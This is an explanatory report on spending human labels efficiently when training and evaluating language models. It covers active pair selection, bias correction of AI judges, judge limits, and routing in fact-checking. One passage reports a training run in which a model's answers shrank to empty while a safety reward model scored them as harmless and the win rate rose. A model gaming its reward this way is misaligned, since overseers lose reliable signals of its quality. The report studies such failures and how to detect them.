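The algorithm with the guarantee was tested only on artificial data. In that data, 60 of the 100 pairs had clear winners, and the other 40 were near-ties that all tested almost the same feature. Closest-pair selection used most of its labels on those 40 and did far worse than every other method, including random selection. A buyer could run into the same problem if a batch of 50 near-ties were 50 versions of one question.

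### Ranking outputs in a Swiss tournament

Near-ties are more useful when the goal is to rank a fixed set of outputs. A Swiss chess tournament pairs players with similar scores in each round, so strong players don't waste games on weak ones. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts this into a method called Swiss InfoGain. It begins with random pairs, updates each item's rating after every round, and chooses new pairs with the highest p(1 − p).

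Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested Swiss InfoGain on 100 simulated items whose true scores followed a bell curve. A formula generated the outcome of each comparison, so no person or language model supplied labels. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard approach of comparing random pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, which they count as a reduction of about 86%.

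That saving may not carry over to training a reward model. One hundred items form only 4,950 different pairs, so 17,500 comparisons cover each pair about 3.5 times on average. Each comparison improves the ratings of two of the items the buyer wants to rank. A reward model, however, has to score answers that no one has compared, and a near-tied pair in its training data may be two versions of the same sentence. Swiss InfoGain is better suited to ranking 100 candidate answers or prompts for a chatbot, if raters are available for several rounds.

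### Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared many rules for selecting which pair of answers to label, using the same prompts. For each prompt, they generated answers with 30 open-weight language models of different sizes, and an ensemble estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. An AI judge then labelled the selected pair by scoring both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following.

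Their two new rules favor pairs of answers with a large gap in estimated reward. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws plausible rewards at random from the ensemble's estimates and pairs an answer that comes out highest with one that comes out lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible reward for one answer and the lowest plausible reward for the other, based on the ensemble's estimates. Both rules therefore still explore uncertain answers.

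The table gives the improvement over the starting model, Tulu 3 8B, in percentage points. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward-model column comes from RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer.

| How the pairs were chosen | Language model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
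| Two answers likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better DPO model than 60,000 random pairs did. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs selected this way to match the full dataset without active selection. Selecting the most uncertain pairs did worse than random selection for DPO. The reward model scored slightly higher with uncertain pairs than with random ones, but the difference was within the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise.

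The last row of the table matters most to someone paying human raters, because its method had the highest DPO average without using any labels. The method assumes that the answer from Qwen 3 32B is better than the one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. However, its lead came mainly from AlpacaEval 2, and it did badly with two alternatives to DPO and produced a poor reward model.

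When one answer is obviously better, a rater's choice is predictable. Much of the benefit for DPO therefore seems to come from showing the model good and bad answers rather than from learning which answer people prefer. A buyer could leave most of the obvious pairs to an AI judge or a rule based on model size, check a few of them, and save the raters for pairs where their choice is uncertain.

### Claims of a tenfold saving

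Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report one of the largest savings. Their method matched a model trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. At 40 cents a label, that would reduce the cost from $80,000 to under $8,000.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a varied set of prompts. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the ensemble chose the pair whose outcome its networks disagreed about most. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. Its choices varied randomly according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but didn't include errors caused by fatigue or misread instructions. The same reward model calculated the final win rates, so the test can't show whether people would prefer the answers.

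Better selection accounts for only part of the saving. The comparison model was trained "offline", with all labels collected on the starting model's answers. The new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, so later labels were on the improved model's answers. Even with randomly chosen pairs, frequent updates did much better than offline training. The updates worked well only after Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing partway through training.

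They also project that one million labels could match a billion offline labels. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested, so it is too speculative to use in a budget.

Other recent work on online training also tries to direct labels towards outputs where the uncertainty is worth reducing. Li and Yan (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that labels should reduce uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the language model. For instance, finding out which of two terrible answers is worse won't help a chatbot that would give neither. The method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses past labels to identify uncertain kinds of answer and encourages the model to explore them. Zhang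 reports consistent gains over strong alternatives.

### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from actively selecting which pairs of answers to label. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Each model repeatedly wrote new answers, received labels on some pairs and trained on those pairs with DPO. Reward models and models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family supplied the labels and the win rates.

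Their selector first chose prompts with high entropy, where the model spread its probability over many possible answers. Among those prompts, it took the answer pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward depends on how much more probable it is under the model than under a reference copy. The selector therefore chose uncertain prompts but clear pairs, so its results are not a direct test of near-ties.

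With GPT-5 models as judges, random selection had the higher average win rate in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. On instruction-following, for example, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version 55% of the time after training on random pairs and 49% after training on actively selected ones. Results with the other judges were mixed. When Skywork, a strong open reward model, judged instruction-following, active selection had the higher average win rate for all three models tested, but results varied widely between runs.

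Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time matters when an AI judge supplies cheap labels, but much less with human raters. If a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, less than half the price of one crowd label. A stronger argument against active selection is that it brought no reliable improvement.

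Active selection did prevent some failures. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs when the judge was Beaver, a safety reward model, and by 12.4 points when it was DeBERTa, a weaker one. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. Only some of the runs with random pairs collapsed, so individual runs differed widely from these averages. The protection didn't extend to instruction-following, where Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with both methods when Skywork was the judge. On the same task, with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points with active selection but gained 1 point with random pairs.

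Win rates alone would have hidden these failures. In some harmlessness runs, the win rate according to DeBERTa rose above 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. One model, asked what naphthalene does, replied with a claim about an election. In a Gemma-2B run judged by Beaver, the average answer fell from 206 characters to zero, yet the win rate rose above 70%. Beaver apparently scored empty answers as harmless. A human rater would have noticed the empty answers, but a buyer who relies on an AI judge should also test the model on ordinary questions and read some of its answers.

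### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they trained, where the labels came from and what they used for comparison.

| Selection rule | What the labels trained | Source of labels | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty | Simple reward model | People, from an existing dataset | Random pairs and four other rules | Higher accuracy |
| Swiss InfoGain | Ranking of 100 items | Formula | Random pairs | About 86% fewer comparisons |
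| DRTS and DeltaUCB | 8-billion-parameter model, with DPO | AI judge | Random pairs | At least 83% fewer labels |
| Ensemble disagreement | 9-billion-parameter model, with a reward model | Reward model | Offline training | Over 90% fewer labels |
| High entropy, then large gap | Models of up to 7 billion parameters, with online DPO | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs | No consistent gain |

Much of the disagreement over whether to label near-ties comes from differences in training method. A ranking or reward model has to learn where one answer becomes better than another, so labels on doubtful pairs can help. DPO also learns from the answers themselves, so a pair with a clear contrast gives it a good answer to move towards and a bad one to avoid.

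This doesn't explain why a preference for large gaps worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues, since both used DPO. One reason may be how much their candidate answers varied in quality. Melikidze and colleagues used thirty models of different sizes, which produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so finding them can help a lot. Oh and colleagues chose among a single model's answers, which probably varied less. They suggest that random pairs from the current model are already informative enough.

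The selector used by Oh and colleagues also had less information than the one used by Melikidze and colleagues, which estimated rewards with an ensemble trained on the labels collected so far. Oh and colleagues used implicit rewards, which come from comparing the model with its reference copy. The two are identical at the start of training, so every reward gap is zero, and at first the selector can distinguish prompts only by entropy. Oh and colleagues tested only this active method, so their result is weak evidence against ensembles.

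Only Zhao and Jun used human labels, and those already existed. None of these studies shows that active selection saves money when people label new outputs during training. A rule that always picks predictions near 50% could keep sending raters a joke that divides people evenly, even after their labels have measured the split accurately. Picking outputs on which an ensemble's networks disagree avoids this if the networks all learn to predict 50% for the joke.

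For a small project, a reasonable default is to remove near-duplicate answers and then select at random. A buyer who already has a reward model can test active selection by labelling 500 random pairs and 500 selected pairs from the same pool, training a model on each set, and comparing the two models on another 500 random pairs. At 40 cents each, the 1,500 labels cost $600. If the models are right about 70% of the time, each measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test can detect a large benefit but not a small one.

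The test pairs have to be chosen at random because selected outputs aren't typical of what the model produces. If a buyer sends raters the most doubtful answers and 60% of them pass, the pass rate for all answers may be much higher. To estimate the overall rate, the buyer needs a separate random sample or a correction for each output's chance of selection.

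## How can a few human labels correct many AI labels?

An AI judge can label thousands of outputs for a few dollars, which nearly eliminates sampling error. The judge's own mistakes remain, however, so the average can still be wrong.

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 randomly chosen chatbot answers and passes 80% of them. The 95% margin of error is 0.8 percentage points. If human raters would have passed only 70%, the true rate is far outside that interval, and another 10,000 AI labels would narrow the interval without moving it toward 70%.

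Real judges can have biases this large. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 568 conversations from R-Judge, a public benchmark in which experts marked whether an AI agent's behaviour was risky. Claude flagged 65.5% of the conversations, and the experts flagged 52.5%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still have such a bias, putting a model's score 10 points too high or too low. The bias can differ between models, so the judge's ranking of two models is certain to be right only if they are more than 20 points apart.

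The ranking can even be reversed. Suppose a judge marks models' yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. A model loses a mark for each of those extra correct answers because it contradicts the judge, so the best model ranks last.

In simulations, Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest where agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

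### Measuring the gap

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to remove the bias from many AI labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The judge labels a large random sample of N outputs. Raters and the judge then both label another n outputs, drawn at random from the same source. The estimate is

judge's average on the N outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the n outputs.

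Suppose that raters label 200 answers in addition to the 10,000 that the judge has labelled.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pass | 134 | 4 | 138 |
| Raters fail | 24 | 38 | 62 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The judge passes 79% of these answers and the raters pass 69%, so the average gap is −10 points. Adding it to the judge's 80% pass rate on the large sample gives a corrected rate of 70%.

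This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is lenient, strict or guessing. Let J be the share of all outputs that the judge would pass and H the share that raters would pass. On average, the first term equals J and the second equals H − J, so J cancels out and their sum is H. A worse judge does make the estimate less precise.

The cancellation requires both samples to come from the same population. If humans labeled conversations from June and the AI judge labeled conversations from September, the judge's leniency may have changed as users asked about different things. The method also estimates what these human raters would say, so any mistake they all make stays in the result. Because a judge's bias depends on the model it evaluates, a buyer who tests a new model needs new human labels to measure the gap again.

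An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uses the judge's error rates instead of the average gap. In the example, the judge passes 97.1% of the answers that raters pass and fails 61.3% of those that raters fail. The corrected pass rate is

(0.80 + 0.613 − 1) / (0.971 + 0.613 − 1) = 0.707.

The two methods give similar answers here, but dividing by a small number magnifies sampling errors. If the two rates added up to 1.2, the denominator would be 0.2, and an error of 2 points in the judge's average would become 10 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has the lower variance in large samples, and it also had less bias in their simulations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a constrained statistical model, and an extension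 lets those rates vary between kinds of output.

### How much weight the judge should get

If the judge's verdicts are nearly random, correcting them adds more noise than the large sample removes. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on n + λ × (judge's average on N − judge's average on n).

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it is the human average alone. In the example, the judge passes 80% of the large sample but 79% of the small one, which suggests that the 200 answers happened to be slightly worse than usual. The weight λ determines how much to adjust for that. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased, because the judge's two averages have the same expected value.

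When N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(human) + λ² Var(judge) − 2λ Cov(human, judge)] / n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge), the slope of the line that best predicts human labels from the judge's. Substituting that weight gives

Var(human) × (1 − r²) / n,

where r is the correlation between human and AI labels. Human labels alone would need a sample of n / (1 − r²) to be as precise, so that is the effective sample size.

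The correlation in the example is 0.66, so with unlimited AI labels, 200 human labels would give as precise an estimate as 357 human labels alone. With 10,000 AI labels, the best weight is 0.74 and the effective sample size is about 351. The estimate becomes 69.7%, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, compared with 6.4 points for human labels alone.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a planning rule: r² is roughly the share of human labels that the judge saves. Measuring a 70% pass rate to within 5 points takes 323 human labels without a judge, or about 181 with the judge in the example. At $90 a label, the judge saves nearly $12,800. If both human and judge give only pass or fail, no other unbiased method that relies on the judge's verdicts can do better in large samples.

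### From agreement to effective sample size

Evaluators usually report how often a judge agrees with people, not the correlation between their labels. When people and the judge each pass half the outputs, an agreement rate of *a* corresponds to a correlation of 2*a* − 1.

| Agreement | Correlation (r) | Share of labels saved (r²) | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% | 208 |
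| 68.34% | 0.37 | 13% | 231 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% | 313 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% | 556 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% | 1,053 |

The second row uses GPT-5.2's reported agreement with people on chatbot preferences. Unlimited free labels from GPT-5.2 would give a buyer with 200 human labels the equivalent of only 31 more human labels. Those 31 are worth $2,790 at $90 each, or about $12 at the crowd rate of 40 cents. For roughly $12, a buyer could also get 10,000 AI labels at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2 labels on short comments.

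Agreement is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness when most outputs pass. Suppose people and the judge each pass 90% of outputs and agree on 90%, as in the earlier kappa example. The correlation is then 0.44 instead of 0.80, and 200 human labels are worth 249 instead of 556. A judge that passed 90% at random would have the right average and a high agreement rate but add nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can add nothing at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%. The judge's average is right in such a case, but the buyer would need as many human labels to confirm it as to measure the average directly.

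When a buyer wants to know the average difference between two models' scores, the number of human labels saved depends on how well the judge's score differences correlate with the human score differences across prompts. A judge may be good at telling easy prompts from hard ones but unable to tell which model answered a given prompt better. Its scores then correlate well with human scores for each model separately but save almost no human labels in the comparison.

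In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) therefore rank automatic metrics by the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A value of 0.4 means the metric saves about 40% of the human labels. They tested the approach on six sets of machine translation results, where scoring both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs. A metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher can also save labels, because its weight becomes negative.

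### The factor-of-two limit

People most want help from AI judges when they evaluate the newest models, and these may be better than the judge. For this case, Dorner and colleagues prove that an AI judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The theorem applies when

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the human labels ≤ model's true score.

Under this condition r² is at most 0.5, so the effective sample size is at most 2n, however many AI labels the buyer collects.

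For example, suppose a model passes 90% of the time and the judge agrees with the human labels on 90% of outputs. In 1,000 outputs, there are 100 real failures and 100 mistakes by the judge. The judge's labels are most informative if it catches every real failure and all 100 mistakes are false alarms. Half of its 200 flags are then wrong. The squared correlation between its labels and the human labels is 0.44, so 200 human labels are worth 360, a multiplier of 1.8. If failures are rarer but there is still one false alarm per real failure, the multiplier gets closer to two but never exceeds it.

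In safety monitoring, a judge with a high agreement rate can still meet the theorem's condition. If 99% of a model's outputs are safe and the judge is right 98% of the time, the judge makes two mistakes for every unsafe output. At best, it makes the human labels about 1.5 times as useful.

The figure of 556 in the table is consistent with the theorem because the judge's agreement with people there (90%) is higher than the model's pass rate (50%). More generally, if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could in principle make each human label worth eight.

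The limit also assumes that human and AI labels are both pass or fail, that the human-labelled outputs are a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased. The estimator is also assumed to treat the judge as a black box, without modelling which prompts the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but they prove this extension only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

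The comparison between agreement and score also makes most sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. A judge that can run a program's tests, or look up the answer in a source the model didn't have, may be much more accurate than the model, in which case the limit doesn't apply.

In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, the possible gain was usually below two even where the theorem didn't require it to be. With pass/fail verdicts on exam questions, it exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On chatbot comparisons judged by GPT-4, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Judges have improved since then, but so have the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends only on which of the two is better.

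The 2026 results from Martinon and colleagues fit this pattern. They hid all but 100 of the expert labels on R-Judge and repeated this 1,000 times with different random samples. Claude's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the experts', and combining them with the 100 expert labels gave an estimate about as precise as 143 expert labels would give alone. With unlimited AI labels the formula would give 153, but only 468 conversations remained for Claude to label alone. Despite Claude's 13-point bias, the corrected confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, while the intervals from Claude's labels alone almost never did.

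### When raters don't see a random sample

Buyers often send raters the outputs that look most doubtful, either to train a model through active selection or to find rare failures. The gap between the human labels and the judge's labels is usually larger on those outputs than overall, so adding the gap from those outputs to the judge's average overcorrects.

Suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 outputs and passed 80% of them. It was confident about 9,000 and unsure about 1,000, and raters check 100 from each group.

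| Judge's confidence | Outputs | Checked by raters | Selection probability | Weight | Net wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,000 | 100 | 1/90 | 90 | 5 |
| Low | 1,000 | 100 | 1/10 | 10 | 40 |

The raters find 45 net wrong passes in 200 outputs, 5 in the first group and 40 in the second. Each checked output in the first group represents 90 outputs, and each one in the second represents 10, so the weighted correction is (5 × 90 + 40 × 10) / 10,000, or 8.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's average of 80% gives a pass rate of 71.5%. Without the weights, the correction would be 45 / 200, or 22.5 points, and the pass rate would wrongly come out as 57.5%.

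Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the correction separately for each output. An output that no rater has checked keeps its AI label. An output that a rater has checked gets

AI label + (human label − AI label) / selection probability.

If an output has a one in ten chance of being selected for human labeling, its correction is ten times the gap between its human and AI labels when it is selected, and zero otherwise. On average the correction equals the gap, so the result is unbiased. The buyer has to record each selection probability when drawing the sample, because it is hard to reconstruct later.

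Large weights make the estimate less stable. In the example, each wrong pass in the high-confidence group lowers the estimate by 0.9 points, so finding eight instead of five would lower it by a further 2.7 points. If raters check only the low-confidence outputs, the others have a selection probability of zero, and no weight can correct for their absence. Some of the budget therefore has to go to outputs that the judge seems to have labelled correctly.

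*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method for checking whether an update has made a model worse. Inputs on which the old and new versions agree can't show any difference, so raters see only disagreements. If the versions disagree on 5% of inputs, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 1,900 that need no label. The buyer can use an AI judge's scores to send raters the most suspicious disagreements, as long as every disagreement has a minimum chance of selection and the buyer decides what to label before seeing the label. Under these rules, a biased or outdated judge can waste labels but can't invalidate the statistical guarantee.

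Public leaderboards have the same problem when they use earlier votes to choose which models to compare. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, point out that without a correction, the pairs a platform compares most often can influence the scores too much, even with unlimited votes. They weight each vote by one over the probability of choosing that pair and add an AI judge's predictions. In experiments on synthetic data, this reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. They also prove that a platform with an imperfect judge must keep making some random comparisons, although a better judge reduces how many it needs. More precision would be useful. In October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where users vote on answers, could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

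Selecting outputs by the judge's uncertainty may not help enough to justify the extra work. On R-Judge, choosing conversations where Claude reported low confidence made 100 labels as useful as 148, compared with 143 for a simple random sample. Dividing the conversations into five application areas, such as finance and programming, and correcting each area separately raised the figure to 157. The number of outputs selected also varies when a program decides independently whether to select each one, so a buyer who expects 200 labels could easily need 215 and should keep some money in reserve.

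### Problems with very few labels

The formulas assume large samples and can be badly wrong with only a handful of labels. If a judge disagrees with raters on 10% of outputs, about one in five samples of 15 outputs will contain no disagreement. The measured gap and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the standard formula gives a very narrow interval around the judge's biased average. With 50 labels, only about one in 200 samples will contain no disagreement.

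Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels for the usual confidence intervals. If the buyer corrects groups separately, they recommend at least 50 in each group, so five application areas would need 250. With fewer than 50, they recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the labelled outputs. But resampling can't supply disagreements that the sample doesn't contain, and Arawjo warns that bootstrap intervals are often unreliable in small AI evaluations. His software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

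The weight is another source of error, because the buyer has to estimate it from the same few labels. For scores that follow a bell curve, r² must be greater than 1 / (n − 2) for an estimated weight to improve on human labels alone. With 15 labels, the correlation r has to exceed 0.28 for the judge to help. To limit this error, Arawjo's method pulls an uncertain weight towards a more stable value, and it widens the interval to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

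To compare two systems, Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test, which randomly reverses the direction of the observed differences many times and checks how often a result as large as the real one appears by chance. The test doesn't assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, but it does assume that the human and automatic differences are spread symmetrically around their averages. That assumption may fail if one system is usually slightly better but occasionally much worse.

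As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. With balanced pass/fail labels, these thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% agreement, so GPT-5.2's 68.34% on chatbot preferences is below both. A small pilot may not show whether a judge meets these thresholds. If 50 labels give a correlation of 0.6, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.75, and the judge could make each human label worth anywhere from 1.2 to 2.3 labels.

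### Getting more information from the judges

A pass-or-fail label from an AI judge leaves out how uncertain the judge was. Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category on three sets of social-science texts. They compared using those probabilities with using only the most likely category. The task was to estimate how the human labels varied between sources, such as how much more hate speech appeared on one platform than another. After correction with human labels, the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8%. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, that is like having 7% to 59% more labels. Without the correction, the probabilities gave smaller errors in only five of the nine.

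The simplest correction in these experiments gave the judge full weight, and on the hate-speech data it was sometimes less accurate than ignoring the judge. With GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities, the error was 5.78 percentage points, compared with 5.23 for human labels alone. A version that learned from the human labels how to use the judge's probabilities reduced the error to 4.81 points.

Using one overall weight can also lose useful information from a judge that is accurate on some outputs and misleading on others. Suppose a judge's scores rise with human scores on short answers and fall with them on long ones. The two patterns may cancel, so that both the overall correlation and the weight are zero. Xu and Sun (2026) solve this in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* by using the judge only where it is informative. In an artificial example where the ordinary method gains nothing,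 using the judge's predictions on half of the data reduces the variance by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to outputs with and without human labels.

Several judges can supply more information than one, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that even the weaker ones should be kept when labelled data are available to calibrate the judges. On RewardBench 2, keeping all the judges gave a log loss of 0.006, about half the 0.013 for the five most accurate. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer. The two figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 99.4% and 98.7%, so both panels did very well.

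A weak judge can help because calibration against human labels shows how to interpret its verdicts. If the judge fails many good answers but almost never passes a bad one, a pass is strong evidence that an answer is good, even though the judge's accuracy is low. Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, and each added judge means more to estimate from the human labels.

The labels that calibrate a panel shouldn't also measure its remaining bias, because the panel will fit those labels unusually well and the bias will look too small. A buyer with 200 labels can divide them into five groups of 40, calibrate the panel on four groups, measure the remaining bias on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been left out once. This procedure, called cross-fitting, lets each label serve both purposes, but never in the same round.

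Tensor factorisation can predict human verdicts when several AI judges have scored several models on the same prompts. It arranges the scores in a three-way table of prompts, models and raters, with people as one more rater, and describes each prompt, model and rater by a short list of numbers:

score ≈ a₁b₁c₁ + a₂b₂c₂ + … + a₅b₅c₅.

The a's describe the prompt, the b's the model and the c's the rater. The AI judges' scores fill most of the table and determine the a's and b's, so the human labels only have to determine the five c's that describe people. That may take a few dozen labels instead of thousands. The method works badly if people care about something that none of the judges' scores reflect, such as whether a joke is funny, and its predictions are not guaranteed to be unbiased. A buyer can still use the predictions in place of the judge's labels in prediction-powered inference, with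 a separate random sample of human labels to measure how much the predictions differ from them.

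## How should people and AI judges share the labelling?

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but leaves individual labels unchanged. A buyer who needs each label to be right, for instance to block false answers, must decide which outputs a person should check and what that person should see. In confidence-based routing, the buyer accepts the AI judge's label where its confidence is high and asks people to label the rest. With rater assistance, a person still gives the label but first sees some of the AI's work, such as the sources it found or its verdict. A buyer can combine the two, but routing changes which kinds of assistance help.

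### Routing in a fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested both arrangements at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks that people had written. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict from the remaining 33 or so. The judge's confidence was the share of those runs that gave this verdict. If 25 of 33 runs ended in "accurate", the confidence would be 0.76.

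The AI judge matched the gold label on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for single crowd workers and 80.6% for their majority vote (an appendix gives 84.7%). But as the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy dropped faster than people's. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people and using the AI's labels for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

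The gain follows from a short formula:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those outputs)

= 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points.

Routing 280 sentences to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The AI was right on about 169 of those sentences and people were right on about 200, so routing produced about 30 more correct labels. The gain depends on choosing the right sentences. Sending people 280 random sentences would have lowered accuracy to about 86.7%, because people were worse than the AI on the typical sentence.

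A higher threshold sends more sentences to people, which helps only while people are more accurate than the AI on those extra sentences. In this study, a range of thresholds below 0.74 did better than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best on these same 1,918 sentences, so the 1.6-point gain may be slightly overstated. A buyer can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one half of a gold-labelled sample and measuring the gain on the other half.

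Routing also reduces human work. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences need 1,540 ratings, while the full set needs about 10,500.

### What to show the rater

Early results on assistance were mixed. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of computer code to help people find bugs. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Finding more of the real problems also meant inventing more false ones.

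An AI assistant can raise raters' average accuracy and still make them less accurate on some cases. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the DeepMind project before it had results, Bridgers (2024) recommended looking separately at the cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. Raters trust the AI too much if they do worse with it when it is mistaken than they would alone, and too little if they reject its correct advice.

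Suppose raters are right 70% of the time working alone. With an assistant, they are right 90% of the time when the assistant is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the assistant is right on 80% of all outputs, the raters' average rises to 80%. But routing sends raters only the doubtful outputs. If the assistant is right on 60% of those, the raters' average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70%, the same as without it. Testing the assistant on all outputs would therefore overstate its benefit by 10 points.

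Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 crowd workers each. One group worked without assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. The table shows the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI work | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
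| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so raters must have been right on about 45% of the ones it got wrong to average 69.8% overall.

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but also led them to repeat many of its mistakes. Showing the verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. The verdict alone had no statistically clear effect on sentences the AI got wrong.

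One likely explanation is that raters who are given the evidence don't have to search for it, but have no conclusion to copy. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Showing raters search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference. Neither did showing them opposing arguments for the two verdicts, a simple form of debate, although those raters had about twice as much to read as any other group.

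Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still agreed with it when it was wrong, despite warnings and extra pay. Every display included a warning that the AI's work could be misleading. In a separate test, raters who were right at least 80% of the time received a bonus equal to their hourly rate, but this didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, with or without assistance. Raters also worked more slowly with every form of assistance than without any.

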